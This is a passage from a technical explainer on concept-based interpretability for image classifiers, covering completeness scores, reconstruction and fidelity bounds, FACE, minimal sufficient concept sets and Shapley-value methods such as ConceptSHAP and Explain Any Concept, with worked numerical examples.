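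A dictionary can be repeatable and still be wrong. If the true concepts in the two-image example are ears at (1, 0) and fur at (0, 1), the archetypal constraint returns the same two blends every time, because neither image shows one concept alone. The collage test is somewhat reassuring. No collage showed an object by itself, yet the archetypal version detected the objects much more accurately than the TopK autoencoder on both DINOv2 and ResNet50, scoring 96.3% against 81.5% on ResNet50.

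The archetypal directions also match the class weight vectors better, both on ConvNeXt and on other models. On ResNet50, with 32,000 directions, the average similarity was 0.62 for a relaxed archetypal version and 0.31 for the TopK autoencoder. On a vision transformer trained to classify images, the values were 0.50 and 0.29. In these tests, the more repeatable dictionary was also closer to known objects and to directions the classifier uses, although the constraint does not guarantee either result.

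## Whether the concepts suffice to reproduce the prediction

A dictionary can be repeatable and close to the data but still leave out information the classifier needs. An analyst can test for this by discarding the activation and trying to recover the model's output from the concept strengths alone. Sufficiency can be defined for a whole dataset or for a single prediction. A dictionary is sufficient for a dataset if the concept strengths determine the model's outputs for all the images. A set of concepts is sufficient for one prediction if the model still makes that prediction after the analyst removes the other concepts.

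A set of concepts can pass one test and fail the other. "Ears" may be enough to keep the answer "rabbit" for one photograph, but the strength of "ears" alone is not enough to reproduce the model's answers for a whole collection of animals. Conversely, a dictionary of 50 concepts may reproduce every answer in the collection, although each photograph needs only two or three of them.

### The completeness score

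Yeh and colleagues proposed the best-known measure of sufficiency across a dataset. At each position in the feature map, they take the dot product of the activation with each concept direction. They set values below a threshold to zero, because a low value only means that the concept is absent, and scale the remaining strengths at each position to a total length of 1. A small neural network $\psi$ then turns the strengths $u_S(x)$ for a set of concepts $S$ back into an activation, and the model's own head $g$ turns that activation into an answer. With $\mathrm{acc}$ for the share of images given their true label and $\mathrm{acc}_0$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

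$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \frac{\max_{\psi}\ \mathrm{acc}\big(g(\psi(u_S(x)))\big) - \mathrm{acc}_0}{\mathrm{acc}\big(f(x)\big) - \mathrm{acc}_0}.$$

Suppose a classifier for 50 equally common animals is right 90% of the time, and the best $\psi$ reaches 72% accuracy from the concept strengths. Guessing gives 2%, so the score is 0.70/0.88, or about 0.80. Keeping the original head makes the score specific to the model under study and saves computation, because only $\psi$ needs training. In the experiments, $\psi$ has two layers and 500 hidden units. MCD's covered share also measures completeness, but it depends only on the geometry of the classifier's weights, whereas this score depends on predictions on actual images.

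Completeness is a property of a set of concepts and can't always be built up one concept at a time. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes XOR, answering "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present. Each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the others. If the concepts are "ears", "fur" and "grass", someone who knows only whether ears and fur are present still has an even chance of being wrong, because the answer also depends on grass. Any two of the concepts therefore score 0, and all three together score 1. With any number of concepts, the score stays at 0 until the set includes all of them.

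The example is also a problem for TCAV, which measures the effect of a tiny step along one direction. If the head interpolates smoothly between the cases, such a step raises the "yes" score in half of the "yes" images and lowers it in the other half. The TCAV score is then 0.5, which means no effect in Kim and colleagues' significance test, although the answer depends on every concept. A linear head cannot compute XOR, so this extreme case can only arise at a layer followed by non-linear layers.

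Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. They adjust the concept directions and $\psi$ together to maximize the probability that the head assigns to the true labels. Two extra terms keep each direction close to its most similar image patches and keep the directions different from one another. Unlike the factorizations described earlier, this search uses the head.

The first test of the new method used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the labels. Each method had to return five concepts. Twenty people, eight per method, looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and named the most common shape. They identified all five relevant shapes from the new method's concepts, against an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. This is a clear success, but the new method was trained on labels that depend only on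 those five shapes. PCA and k-means were not given this information, so nothing favoured the five relevant shapes over the other ten.

The main test on photographs used an Inception-V3 network that recognizes 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. The researchers extracted 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. The method reached higher completeness than the other methods tested, and much higher completeness than a version of itself without the completeness objective. ConceptSHAP then ranked the concepts by using Shapley values to divide the completeness score among them. Because the classes share concepts, the same concept can be important for several animals. One whose closest patches show grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and another, an oval head with large dark eyes, was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels.

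### Retained information and used information

The completeness score compares the reconstruction's answers with the true labels, not with the network's answers. If the animal network and its reconstruction are each right on 90% of the images but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of the images, and the score is still 1. An analyst most needs an explanation for the images on which they disagree, since one of the two answers is wrong.

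The definition also allows scores above 1. A flexible $\psi$ might learn to correct half of the network's mistakes and so reach 95% accuracy, for a score of about 1.06. The score would then rise because the reconstruction departs from the network's predictions, which makes it a worse account of the network.

Comparing outputs directly removes this problem but not the next one. Any invertible recoding of the activations retains all their information, even if its directions are random. Take the toy layer from before, where (4, 0) is an activation for long ears, and replace the two channels with

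$$u_1 = 0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2, \qquad u_2 = -0.8\,a_1 + 0.6\,a_2.$$

The strengths $u_1$ and $u_2$ are now 2.4 and −3.2. Neither direction means anything, but $\psi$ can rebuild the activation exactly, because $0.6u_1 - 0.8u_2$ gives 4 and $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$ gives 0. Yeh and colleagues' threshold would discard the negative strength, but adding the opposite of each direction to the dictionary would restore it. With as many random directions as channels, or twice as many with a threshold of zero, an analyst can keep everything except the overall length of the activation, which the scaling removes. Using the weight vectors of the classes as the dictionary is also uninformative. In a network with a linear head, the strengths are then the logits apart from a constant, so the dictionary is complete but explains a prediction of "rabbit" only by the network's score for "rabbit".

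Like the TCAR score, the completeness score can be high for a concept that the head ignores. If grass appears in every rabbit photograph and in no others, $\psi$ can learn to produce a typical rabbit activation whenever the strength of "grass" is high, and "grass" gets full credit for the answer. For the same reason, the ranking of the grass concept for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats does not show whether the animal network relies on grass. Yeh and colleagues point out that these animals all live on prairie, which would produce the ranking even if the head ignored grass.

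A low score is more informative than a high one. If no function of the strengths can match the model's accuracy, the model must be using something that the strengths do not contain. In practice the analyst trains one particular $\psi$, so a low score could also mean that the training went badly. A high score shows that the strengths retain the information in some form that $\psi$ can decode, but not that the head uses it in that form or at all.

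Showing that a network uses a concept requires changing the concept and observing the output. Yeh and colleagues did this only for text, with a network that rates film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The researchers then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every review. The average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for a concept of harsh criticism and rose to 0.678 for one of warm praise. The phrases clearly affect the network's output, but each contains more than the concept it was chosen to represent.

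### From reconstruction error to prediction error

Training $\psi$ is one way to measure completeness. Kůr and colleagues show that the reconstruction error, which extraction methods minimize anyway, already limits how incomplete the concepts can be. They compare outputs with the model's own outputs $f(x)$ and use root-mean-square errors over the images. With $a = h(x)$ for the activation and $\hat a$ for its reconstruction, the three errors are

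$$\mathrm{RE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert g(a) - g(\hat a)\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = \inf_{\theta}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \theta(u(x))\rVert^2}.$$

RE is the reconstruction error. FE, the fidelity error, measures how far the output moves when the head receives the reconstruction instead of the activation. CE, the completeness error, is the smallest error that any function $\theta$ of the concept strengths can achieve. The result is a chain of two inequalities:

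$$\mathrm{CE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L\cdot\mathrm{RE}.$$

The left inequality holds because rebuilding the activation and applying the head is itself a function of the strengths, and so is one of the candidates for $\theta$. The best candidate's error can therefore be no larger. The right inequality uses the head's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a distance between two activations. This means that $\lVert g(a) - g(\hat a)\rVert \le L\lVert a - \hat a\rVert$ for every image, and squaring, averaging over the images and taking the root gives the inequality for the errors.

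Suppose a head has one output and the weights (3, 4). Its constant is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. With a reconstruction error of 0.2, the fidelity and completeness errors are each at most 1. An error of (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2 and points along the weight vector, changes the output by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the maximum. An error of (0.16, −0.12) has the same length but changes the output by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The bound has to allow for the first case because it doesn't take the direction of the error into account.

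The gap between completeness and fidelity can also be large. If a faulty method always rebuilt the activation at half its size, this head's output would be halved, so the fidelity error could be considerable. The completeness error would be zero, because $\theta$ could double the result.

The guarantee has two limits when applied to a particular photograph. First, the errors are averages, so a root-mean-square error of 1 over 10,000 images allows one output to be wrong by 100 if the others are exact. Second, $\theta$ can be any function, including a lookup table. A single random direction will usually give every image in a finite dataset a different strength, and $\theta$ can then return the stored output for each one, with a completeness error of zero. The definition is therefore useful only for a whole population of images, or with a restricted $\theta$ and a test on new images.

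Kůr and colleagues did use new images to check the bounds on a ResNet-50. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 ImageNet photographs, fitted the concepts on one half and measured the errors on the other. They tried PCA, NMF, k-means with graded strengths, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The bound held in every case but was loose. The fidelity error was 25% to 27% of the bound just before the final layer, and 9% to 11% after the last convolutional stage, where the activation is still a 7 × 7 grid.

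They trace the looseness to two causes. Reconstruction errors spread over many directions instead of following the one that the head magnifies most, which reduces their effect to about 26% of the maximum. On the grid, errors at different positions also partly cancel when the network averages over positions, leaving about 38% of that effect. Multiplying the two percentages gives the observed 10%.

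These percentages hardly varied between methods or numbers of concepts. On this network, then, a clearly lower reconstruction error also meant a clearly lower fidelity error, so reconstruction error is a better guide to fidelity than the loose bound suggests. But the fidelity errors were large. For the methods that rebuild the activation as a sum of directions, the root-mean-square error in the predicted class's logit was about 6. If the other logits stayed the same, an error of that size would change the odds between that class and any other by a factor of about 400. With at most 50 concepts shared among 1,000 classes, these methods evidently leave out much of what the head uses.

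A better $\theta$ would probably not have helped much. The researchers fitted new functions from the strengths to the outputs, including a small neural network, and reduced the error by at most 9%. An untested function might do better, so this gives only an upper bound on the completeness error. Still, it suggests that the information is missing from the strengths rather than lost when the method rebuilds the activation. The same paper also bounds a different error, which arises from adding up separate scores for the concepts.

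### FACE: fitting the predictions as well

If reconstruction error is only an indirect guide to the prediction, a method could include the prediction in its objective. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, do this for NMF. Like CRAFT, their method works on one class at a time, with 25 concepts and pooled activations of image crops. It adds a penalty for changing the model's probabilities:

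$$\min_{U\ge 0,\,V\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A - UV^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

Here $p$ contains the class probabilities for the original activation and $q$ those for the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual update rules for NMF do not work with the extra term, so FACE uses gradient descent and resets negative values to zero after each step.

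For any fixed head, the Lipschitz constant limits how much a given reconstruction error can change the predictions, as Kůr and colleagues show, though the limit may be too high to be useful. Bhusal and colleagues point out that a head with large weights can turn a small error into a large change, but they overstate the case when they conclude that a small error gives no control over the predictions.

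The theorem behind FACE is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, and it equals the largest change in the probability of any group of classes. Pinsker's inequality limits it to

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_c |p_c - q_c| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

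A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the distance to $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 70%, the reconstruction gives it between 60% and 80%. (The paper states the bound for the sum of absolute differences but calls that sum total variation. The sum is twice the distance, so its limit here is 0.2.) The most probable answer can still change at a divergence this small. If the model gives "rabbit" 54% and "hare" 46%, and the reconstruction swaps them, the divergence is only 0.013.

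The experiments tested two convolutional networks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, 5,000 everyday scenes from COCO and 4,000 portraits from CelebA, which the networks classified by hair colour or by whether the person wore a hat. The networks had classified all of the images correctly. The table gives the results for one of the networks, ResNet-34. The deletion score is higher when removing the top-ranked concepts reduces the model's accuracy more.

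| Images | Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Reconstruction error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| ImageNet | KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet | Deletion score | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | Reconstruction error | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| COCO | KL divergence | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO | Deletion score | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | Reconstruction error | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 |
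| CelebA | KL divergence | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | Deletion score | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

FACE has the lowest divergence and the highest deletion score throughout, including on the other network, MobileNetV2. In one test, FACE's reconstructions also preserved the model's answer for every class, whereas CRAFT's kept only 40% of the correct answers for "train". A low reconstruction error can go with a high divergence, as it does for ICE. This doesn't contradict the steady ratio that Kůr and colleagues found, because they measured errors in the logits of all classes, while the divergence depends mostly on the few classes with a substantial probability.

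The guarantee is meaningful on CelebA, where a divergence of 0.021 limits the average distance to about 0.10, but the ImageNet limit of 0.33 is too weak to be informative. In a separate analysis of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, where the divergence was 0.302, replacing the activations moved an average of about 27% of the probability between classes.

It is less clear that the penalty caused the improvement. An effective penalty should lower the divergence it penalizes, but when that analysis varied $\lambda$, the divergence was 0.302 for every value from $10^{-25}$, which is practically no penalty, to $10^{-5}$, which the researchers single out as effective. With stronger penalties it rose, to 0.420 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.744 at $10^5$.

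The starting point made a much larger difference. For the class "golf", FACE had a divergence of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92 when it started from a standard approximation of the data, but 1.49 and 0.39 when it started from random numbers. FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six combinations of network and dataset. An extra penalty cannot lower the best achievable reconstruction error, so if the two methods factorized the same activations, part of FACE's advantage must come from the starting point or the optimization. Some evidence favours the penalty. Replacing it with one on the squared difference in logits raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315 and lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. On CelebA, FACE used a far larger $\lambda$ of $10^5$, and the deletion and insertion scores kept improving up to about that value.

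One of the two wider conclusions Bhusal and colleagues draw from the theorem is that a small divergence makes the model behave almost linearly as the concept strengths change. This does not follow, because the divergence compares the outputs at two points and does not measure how the output changes as the strengths move away from them. Even when the reconstruction is perfect and the divergence is zero, softmax is as curved as before.

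FACE's penalty does not establish that the concepts are faithful to the model's reasoning, because it depends on the strengths and the dictionary only through their product $UV^\top$. Two dictionaries that give the same reconstruction also give the same divergence. In the earlier example with the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), every exact dictionary has a divergence of zero, so FACE has no basis for choosing among them. The penalty is useful for ruling out reconstructions that change the prediction, but it cannot identify which division of a good reconstruction into concepts matches the computation in the head.

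In the paper's examples, CRAFT's top concept for rabbits was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE the face. The researchers interpret FACE's top concepts as what the network really relies on. But the lower divergence only supports the claim that the 25 concepts together preserve more of the prediction, not that the top one has been identified correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people can understand the concepts, and that the method does not transfer directly to transformers.

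### Sufficient concepts for one prediction

A concept dictionary that works for a whole dataset doesn't identify which concepts produced the answer for one misclassified photograph. To identify them, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, adapt two definitions from formal logic that researchers had previously applied to pixels and other input features.

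Let $k$ be the model's answer for an image. A set of concepts is sufficient if the answer remains $k$ whichever of the other concepts the analyst removes. A set is decision-changing if removing some or all of its concepts, and no others, changes the answer. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, one that contains no smaller sufficient set. A contrastive explanation is a minimal decision-changing set.

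Consider a head that answers "rabbit" when

$$2\times\text{ears} + \text{fur} + \text{grass} \ge 2,$$

where each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if removed. With all three present the total is 4. Keeping only the ears gives 2, so {ears} is sufficient. Fur or grass alone gives 1, but together they give 2, so {fur, grass} is the other minimal sufficient set.

Removing any single concept leaves a total of at least 2 and does not change the answer. Removing either {ears, fur} or {ears, grass} leaves 1 and changes the answer, so these are the minimal decision-changing sets. Removing fur and grass leaves 2, so the answer stays the same. Removing one concept at a time would therefore suggest that none of the three matters, which is Canizales and colleagues' main objection to earlier work.

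Every decision-changing set shares a member with every sufficient set, because the answer cannot change while any sufficient set remains intact. Logicians call this hitting-set duality, and one of the paper's algorithms uses it to find both kinds of explanation at once. The algorithm repeatedly generates a small set that overlaps with every decision-changing set found so far, and tests whether keeping only that set preserves the answer. If it does, the algorithm shrinks the set to a minimal sufficient one. If it doesn't, everything outside the set forms a decision-changing set, which the algorithm shrinks to a minimal one instead.

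On the rabbit example, the algorithm first proposes the empty set, which is not sufficient. Removing all three concepts therefore changes the answer, and shrinking this set might give the decision-changing set {ears, fur}. The algorithm next proposes {ears}, which overlaps with that set and is sufficient. It then proposes {fur}, which is not sufficient, so the remaining concepts {ears, grass} are also decision-changing. The only set that overlaps with both decision-changing sets without containing {ears} is {fur, grass}, which is sufficient. No candidates remain, so the search ends after four proposals.

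A set of concepts is sufficient if the head keeps its original answer under every combination of removals of the other concepts. With 300 concepts and a set of two, there are $2^{298}$ such combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid testing them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, which means that restoring a concept never turns the original answer into a different one. Removing all the other concepts at once is then the worst case, so a single run of the head is enough to test a set.

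The assumption can fail if a concept counts against the prediction. Suppose the photograph also contains snow, and the head predicts "rabbit" when 2 × ears + fur + grass − 2 × snow is at least 2. The total is 2 with everything present and also 2 with only the ears, so {ears} passes the quick test. But keeping the ears and the snow gives 0, so {ears} isn't sufficient under the full definition, and the only minimal sufficient set is {ears, fur, grass}. The paper reports evidence that the heads it studies are monotonic, but this evidence doesn't guarantee that heads are monotonic in general.

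The researchers in this study build concepts from a list of 150 to 300 words instead of extracting them. They use CLIP's text encoder to turn captions containing each word into a concept direction. Besides CLIP itself, they study ResNet18 and VGG19, which classify either ordinary photographs from ten classes or satellite images. For these two models, they also train linear maps between the model's activations and CLIP's.

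The search can't cover every combination of hundreds of words, so two simpler algorithms supplement it. One tests all sets of up to two concepts. The other collects the explanations found for a group of images, such as all correctly classified cars, and tests each on every other image in the group.

Single images had hundreds or even thousands of explanations, but a few explanations applied to many images. With the best of three ways of removing concepts, five or fewer explanations were enough for every image in each of the four groups in the main analysis to have at least one that applied. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. When the researchers mixed images from different groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share, so the common ones seem to be specific to their group.

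Many explanations mix sensible and strange concepts. One of CLIP's most common explanations for photographs of ships consisted of boat, sausage, wreck and sea. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each among its most common explanations. Canizales and colleagues take such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant features. They add that VGG19's particularly odd explanations may come from the linear maps to CLIP and not from VGG19 itself.

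### How the removal method changes the explanation

All of these results depend on what it means to remove a concept from an activation. The paper compares three methods:

- Orthogonal removal makes the smallest change that reduces the activation's dot product with the removed direction to zero while preserving its dot products with the others.
- SpLiCE writes the activation as a sum of a few concept directions with non-negative strengths and rebuilds it without the removed one.
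- LEACE uses examples labelled for the concept to find the smallest adjustment after which no linear classifier can detect it.

Rebuilding the activation without a concept, as SpLiCE does, and removing the concept orthogonally can lead to different predictions, even with only two concepts. Suppose the direction for ears is (1, 0), the direction for fur is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the head predicts "rabbit" when the two channels add up to at least 1.8. The original total is 2.4, so the prediction is "rabbit". Rebuilding the activation without ears leaves (0.6, 0.8), which totals 1.4, so the prediction changes. Orthogonal removal makes the dot product with ears zero and keeps the dot product with fur at 1.6, which gives (0, 2). The total is then 2, so the prediction is still "rabbit". "Ears" is therefore a contrastive explanation under the first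 method but not under the second.

The differences were large in practice. The table shows the average number of explanations per image, obtained with the algorithm that shares explanations between images, for cars that ResNet18 classified correctly.

| Removal method | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal decision-changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 547.7 | 1,601.7 |
| SpLiCE | 91.6 | 56.2 |
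| LEACE | None found within the limits | 167.3 |

Some of the variation comes from the search, which the researchers limited to a fixed number of steps and ten hours per run. LEACE needs a slow calculation for every combination of concepts, so it had less chance to find sufficient sets. SpLiCE's sum of concepts only approximates the activation, so the prediction can change before the analyst removes any concepts. For VGG19 this happened so often that the researchers left SpLiCE out. No method was consistently best at covering a group of images with few explanations.

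Orthogonal removal avoids SpLiCE's problem, but it leaves in place any part of the activation perpendicular to all the concept directions. A finding that "harbour" is sufficient for "ship" therefore means that it is sufficient together with whatever the word list doesn't cover. The test also removes all the other words on the list at once, which may produce an activation unlike any the head received in training. A minimal set is thus minimal only for a particular word list and removal method, and an analyst relying on one should at least check that it still holds with a different list or method.

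## Shapley values for concepts

Minimal sufficient sets identify concepts that preserve an answer but do not give each concept a score. Removing one concept at a time gives scores, but every score would be zero for the earlier head that answers "rabbit" when 2 × ears + fur + grass is at least 2. Shapley values avoid this by measuring each concept's effect in every combination with the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its players.

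We calculate Shapley values by starting with no concepts and adding them one at a time. A concept's marginal contribution is the change in value when it is added, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders. For the rabbit head, the value is 1 if the answer is "rabbit" and 0 otherwise. In the order ears, fur, grass, the value rises to 1 when the ears are added. In the order fur, grass, ears, it rises when the grass is added. Adding the ears raises the value to 1 in four of the six orders, and adding fur or grass does so in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

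In general, let $N$ be the set of all $m$ concepts and $v(S)$ the value of a subset $S$. The Shapley value of concept $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before concept $i$. For the ears, the empty set has weight 1/3, and {fur} and {grass} have weight 1/6 each. Adding the ears raises the value of each of these sets by 1 and doesn't change the value of {fur, grass}, so the Shapley value of the ears is again 2/3.

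Yeh and colleagues state four properties, or axioms, that together single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set, minus the value of the empty set if that is not zero.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every subset of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two other values, each concept's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

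The axioms determine unique scores only once the analyst has fixed the players and the value of every subset. Using another dictionary, another way of removing concepts, or the logit instead of the probability leads to different scores, which satisfy the axioms equally well. The axioms also refer only to $v$, so they ensure that the scores reflect the model only as closely as $v$ does.

### ConceptSHAP: dividing a completeness score

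In ConceptSHAP, the value of a set of concepts is its completeness score, so the Shapley values describe a whole dataset.

In the XOR example with two concepts, each concept alone has a completeness of 0 and the pair has a completeness of 1. Whichever concept joins second contributes the full 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each concept a Shapley value of 0.5. This value means that the concept accounts for half of the completeness, whereas the TCAV score, which is also 0.5 in this example, means no effect. Two concepts that each contributed 0.5 on their own would get the same Shapley values, so these values do not show that the XOR concepts are useless separately.

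ConceptSHAP also has a form for single classes. It counts only the images whose true label is class $j$, but keeps the small network fitted on all classes:

$$\mathrm{Comp}_j(S) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_j(S) - \mathrm{acc}_{0,j}}{\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_0}.$$

Because the denominator is the same for every class, averaging the class scores, weighted by the number of images, gives the overall completeness. By additivity, the same holds for each concept's share. If rabbits and whales are the only classes and are equally common, and "grass" scores 0.08 for rabbits and 0 for whales, its overall score is 0.04.

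Yeh and colleagues applied this to their network for classifying 50 kinds of animal in the Animals with Attributes photographs. They showed the three highest-scoring concepts for each class. Besides the grass and the oval head with dark eyes, these included a squarer head shared by lions, tigers and gorillas. Some important concepts were backgrounds, such as views of sky or sea and a grey surface like asphalt. The selection left out concepts whose closest image patches were not similar enough to the concept direction, so an important concept that is hard to recognize would not appear.

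The scores for single classes are also imprecise. The evaluation used 2,965 photographs, or about 59 per class, so one photograph changes a class's completeness by about 0.02. An equal split of a completeness of 1 among the 53 concepts would also give each about 0.02. The top few concepts may be reliable, but the order of the rest depends on a few images.

In the film review experiment, ConceptSHAP scores can be compared with how the network's predictions change when phrases are added. The average predicted score was 0.516 without added phrases.

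| Concept | ConceptSHAP score | Average prediction after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: milder negative remarks | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3: remarks on the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism moves the prediction much further than the milder remarks but has a lower ConceptSHAP score, and strong praise likewise scores below remarks on the plot. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder remarks help with mildly negative reviews, which direct criticism misses. ConceptSHAP scores a concept by how much it helps classify more reviews correctly, rather than how far it moves any one prediction. The four scores add up to 0.90, although the completeness was 0.97. By the efficiency property, the two would be equal if the empty set scored zero, so either the empty set scored above zero or the estimates are slightly off.

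### Explain Any Concept: dividing one prediction

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's prediction for a single photograph among regions of that photograph. Its method, EAC, uses SAM to cut out the regions, as HU-MCD does, and treats them as the players. The value of a set of regions is the probability the model gives the predicted class when all other regions are masked. EAC then shows the user the set of regions with the highest total score, which in effect is every region with a positive score.

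The method needs the value of a great many masked images, so it replaces the model with a cheaper surrogate trained for that one photograph. The surrogate's input is a list $b$ of zeros and ones that records which regions are visible:

$$f'(b) = g_{\mathrm{last}}(q(b)).$$

A small network $q$ turns the list into a feature vector, and the model's last layer $g_{\mathrm{last}}$, with its weights fixed, turns the vector into class probabilities. To train $q$, EAC masks random sets of regions, runs the model on the masked images and fits the surrogate to the model's outputs. EAC then estimates the Shapley values from 50,000 samples.

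Sun and colleagues compared EAC on a ResNet-50 with other methods, including LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to masked images; DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the network; and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. Their insertion test reveals regions on a masked image in order of importance and records the area under the curve of the class probability. Their deletion test hides regions in the same order.

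| Test | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| COCO, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 54.6 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 54.7 |
| COCO, deletion (lower is better) | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 44.9 |

EAC is best in every row, though its lead on deletion is small. The paper names DeepLIFT as the runner-up on insertion, but LIME is second in its figures. The comparison doesn't show that Shapley values are the reason for EAC's lead. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but it does so for superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels), while EAC uses SAM's object outlines.

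An ablation compared surrogates for the same Shapley calculation. On ImageNet insertion, EAC scored 81.8 and a plain linear surrogate scored 78.1. The gap was wider on COCO, at 87.1 against 74.9. The linear surrogate was faster, taking 36 seconds per ImageNet photograph compared with 245 for EAC. A surrogate that did not reuse the model's last layer scored only 50.4 on ImageNet and 42.9 on COCO.

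EAC masks pixels, so it needs no spatial feature map. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, its insertion score was 89.6, compared with 76.2 for LIME.

Six graduate students also judged the explanations, with three of them choosing the most understandable of eight for each of 200 photographs. At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, and they chose EAC for 137 of these. This preference is probably due largely to tidy outlines, and it is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

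In another test, the researchers knew part of the correct explanation because they had planted backdoors in a network, so that a small pattern in the image triggered a wrong answer of their choice. Removing the three regions that EAC ranked highest cut the success rate of one such attack from 99% to 4.2%, while the best other method left it at 47%. EAC evidently found regions that contained the trigger. But SAM's regions vary in size, and removing a large region is more likely to remove the trigger.

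### The gap between surrogate and model

EAC computes Shapley values for the surrogate, so efficiency holds for the surrogate's output. Suppose the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.90 for the full photograph and 0.05 for the fully masked one, while the surrogate gives 0.80 and 0.10. The Shapley values then add up to 0.70 instead of 0.85. If the surrogate is within 0.05 of the model on every masked image, each marginal contribution, and so each Shapley value, is within 0.10 of the model's own.

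Sun and colleagues call the surrogate "per-input equivalent", but they report no measure of how closely it matches the model. The insertion and deletion tests only check whether the ranking is useful. The paper describes the fitting as a "simple linear neural network learning scheme". If $q$ is linear, the surrogate's logits are weighted sums of the visible regions, so the surrogate could not represent a logit that rises only when the ears and the fur are visible together. Such interactions are the main reason to use Shapley values.

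A surrogate is not always necessary. A photograph with 15 regions has only 32,768 possible masked versions, fewer than the 50,000 samples, and a modern graphics processor can run a ResNet-50 on all of them in minutes. The Shapley values would then be exact, whereas running the original model with the same sampling took more than 24 hours per photograph. SAM often returns more than 15 regions, but an analyst could merge the smallest ones.

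### Two scores for the same model

ConceptSHAP and EAC use the same formula, but ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to recover the correct labels across a dataset, while EAC measures how much a region changes one prediction. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, runs ConceptSHAP on TCAV directions and notes that ConceptSHAP and TCAV both describe a model's behaviour across a dataset, not on individual inputs.

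The concepts in the XOR model can get very different Shapley scores, all of them correct. ConceptSHAP gives each of the two concepts 0.5. For a single image that contains both ears and fur, the model outputs 0. It also outputs 0 when both are hidden, and 1 when only one is visible. In either order, the first concept added raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each concept's contribution averages to a Shapley value of 0. For an image with ears but no fur, the ears get 1 and the fur gets 0.

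EAC also defines its regions separately for each image, unlike the concepts in a learned dictionary, which are shared across images. It doesn't link the region around one rabbit's ears to the ears in the next photograph, so someone must match the regions before averaging EAC's scores over a class.

### Duplicate concepts

Suppose a rabbit's head is worth 0.6 and the grass 0.3, and the two do not interact. Their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3, so the head ranks first. Another extraction might split the head into two redundant concepts, each worth 0.6 alone and still 0.6 together. Whichever is added first gets the full 0.6 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.3. All three concepts then score 0.3 and the head no longer ranks first, although the model has not changed.

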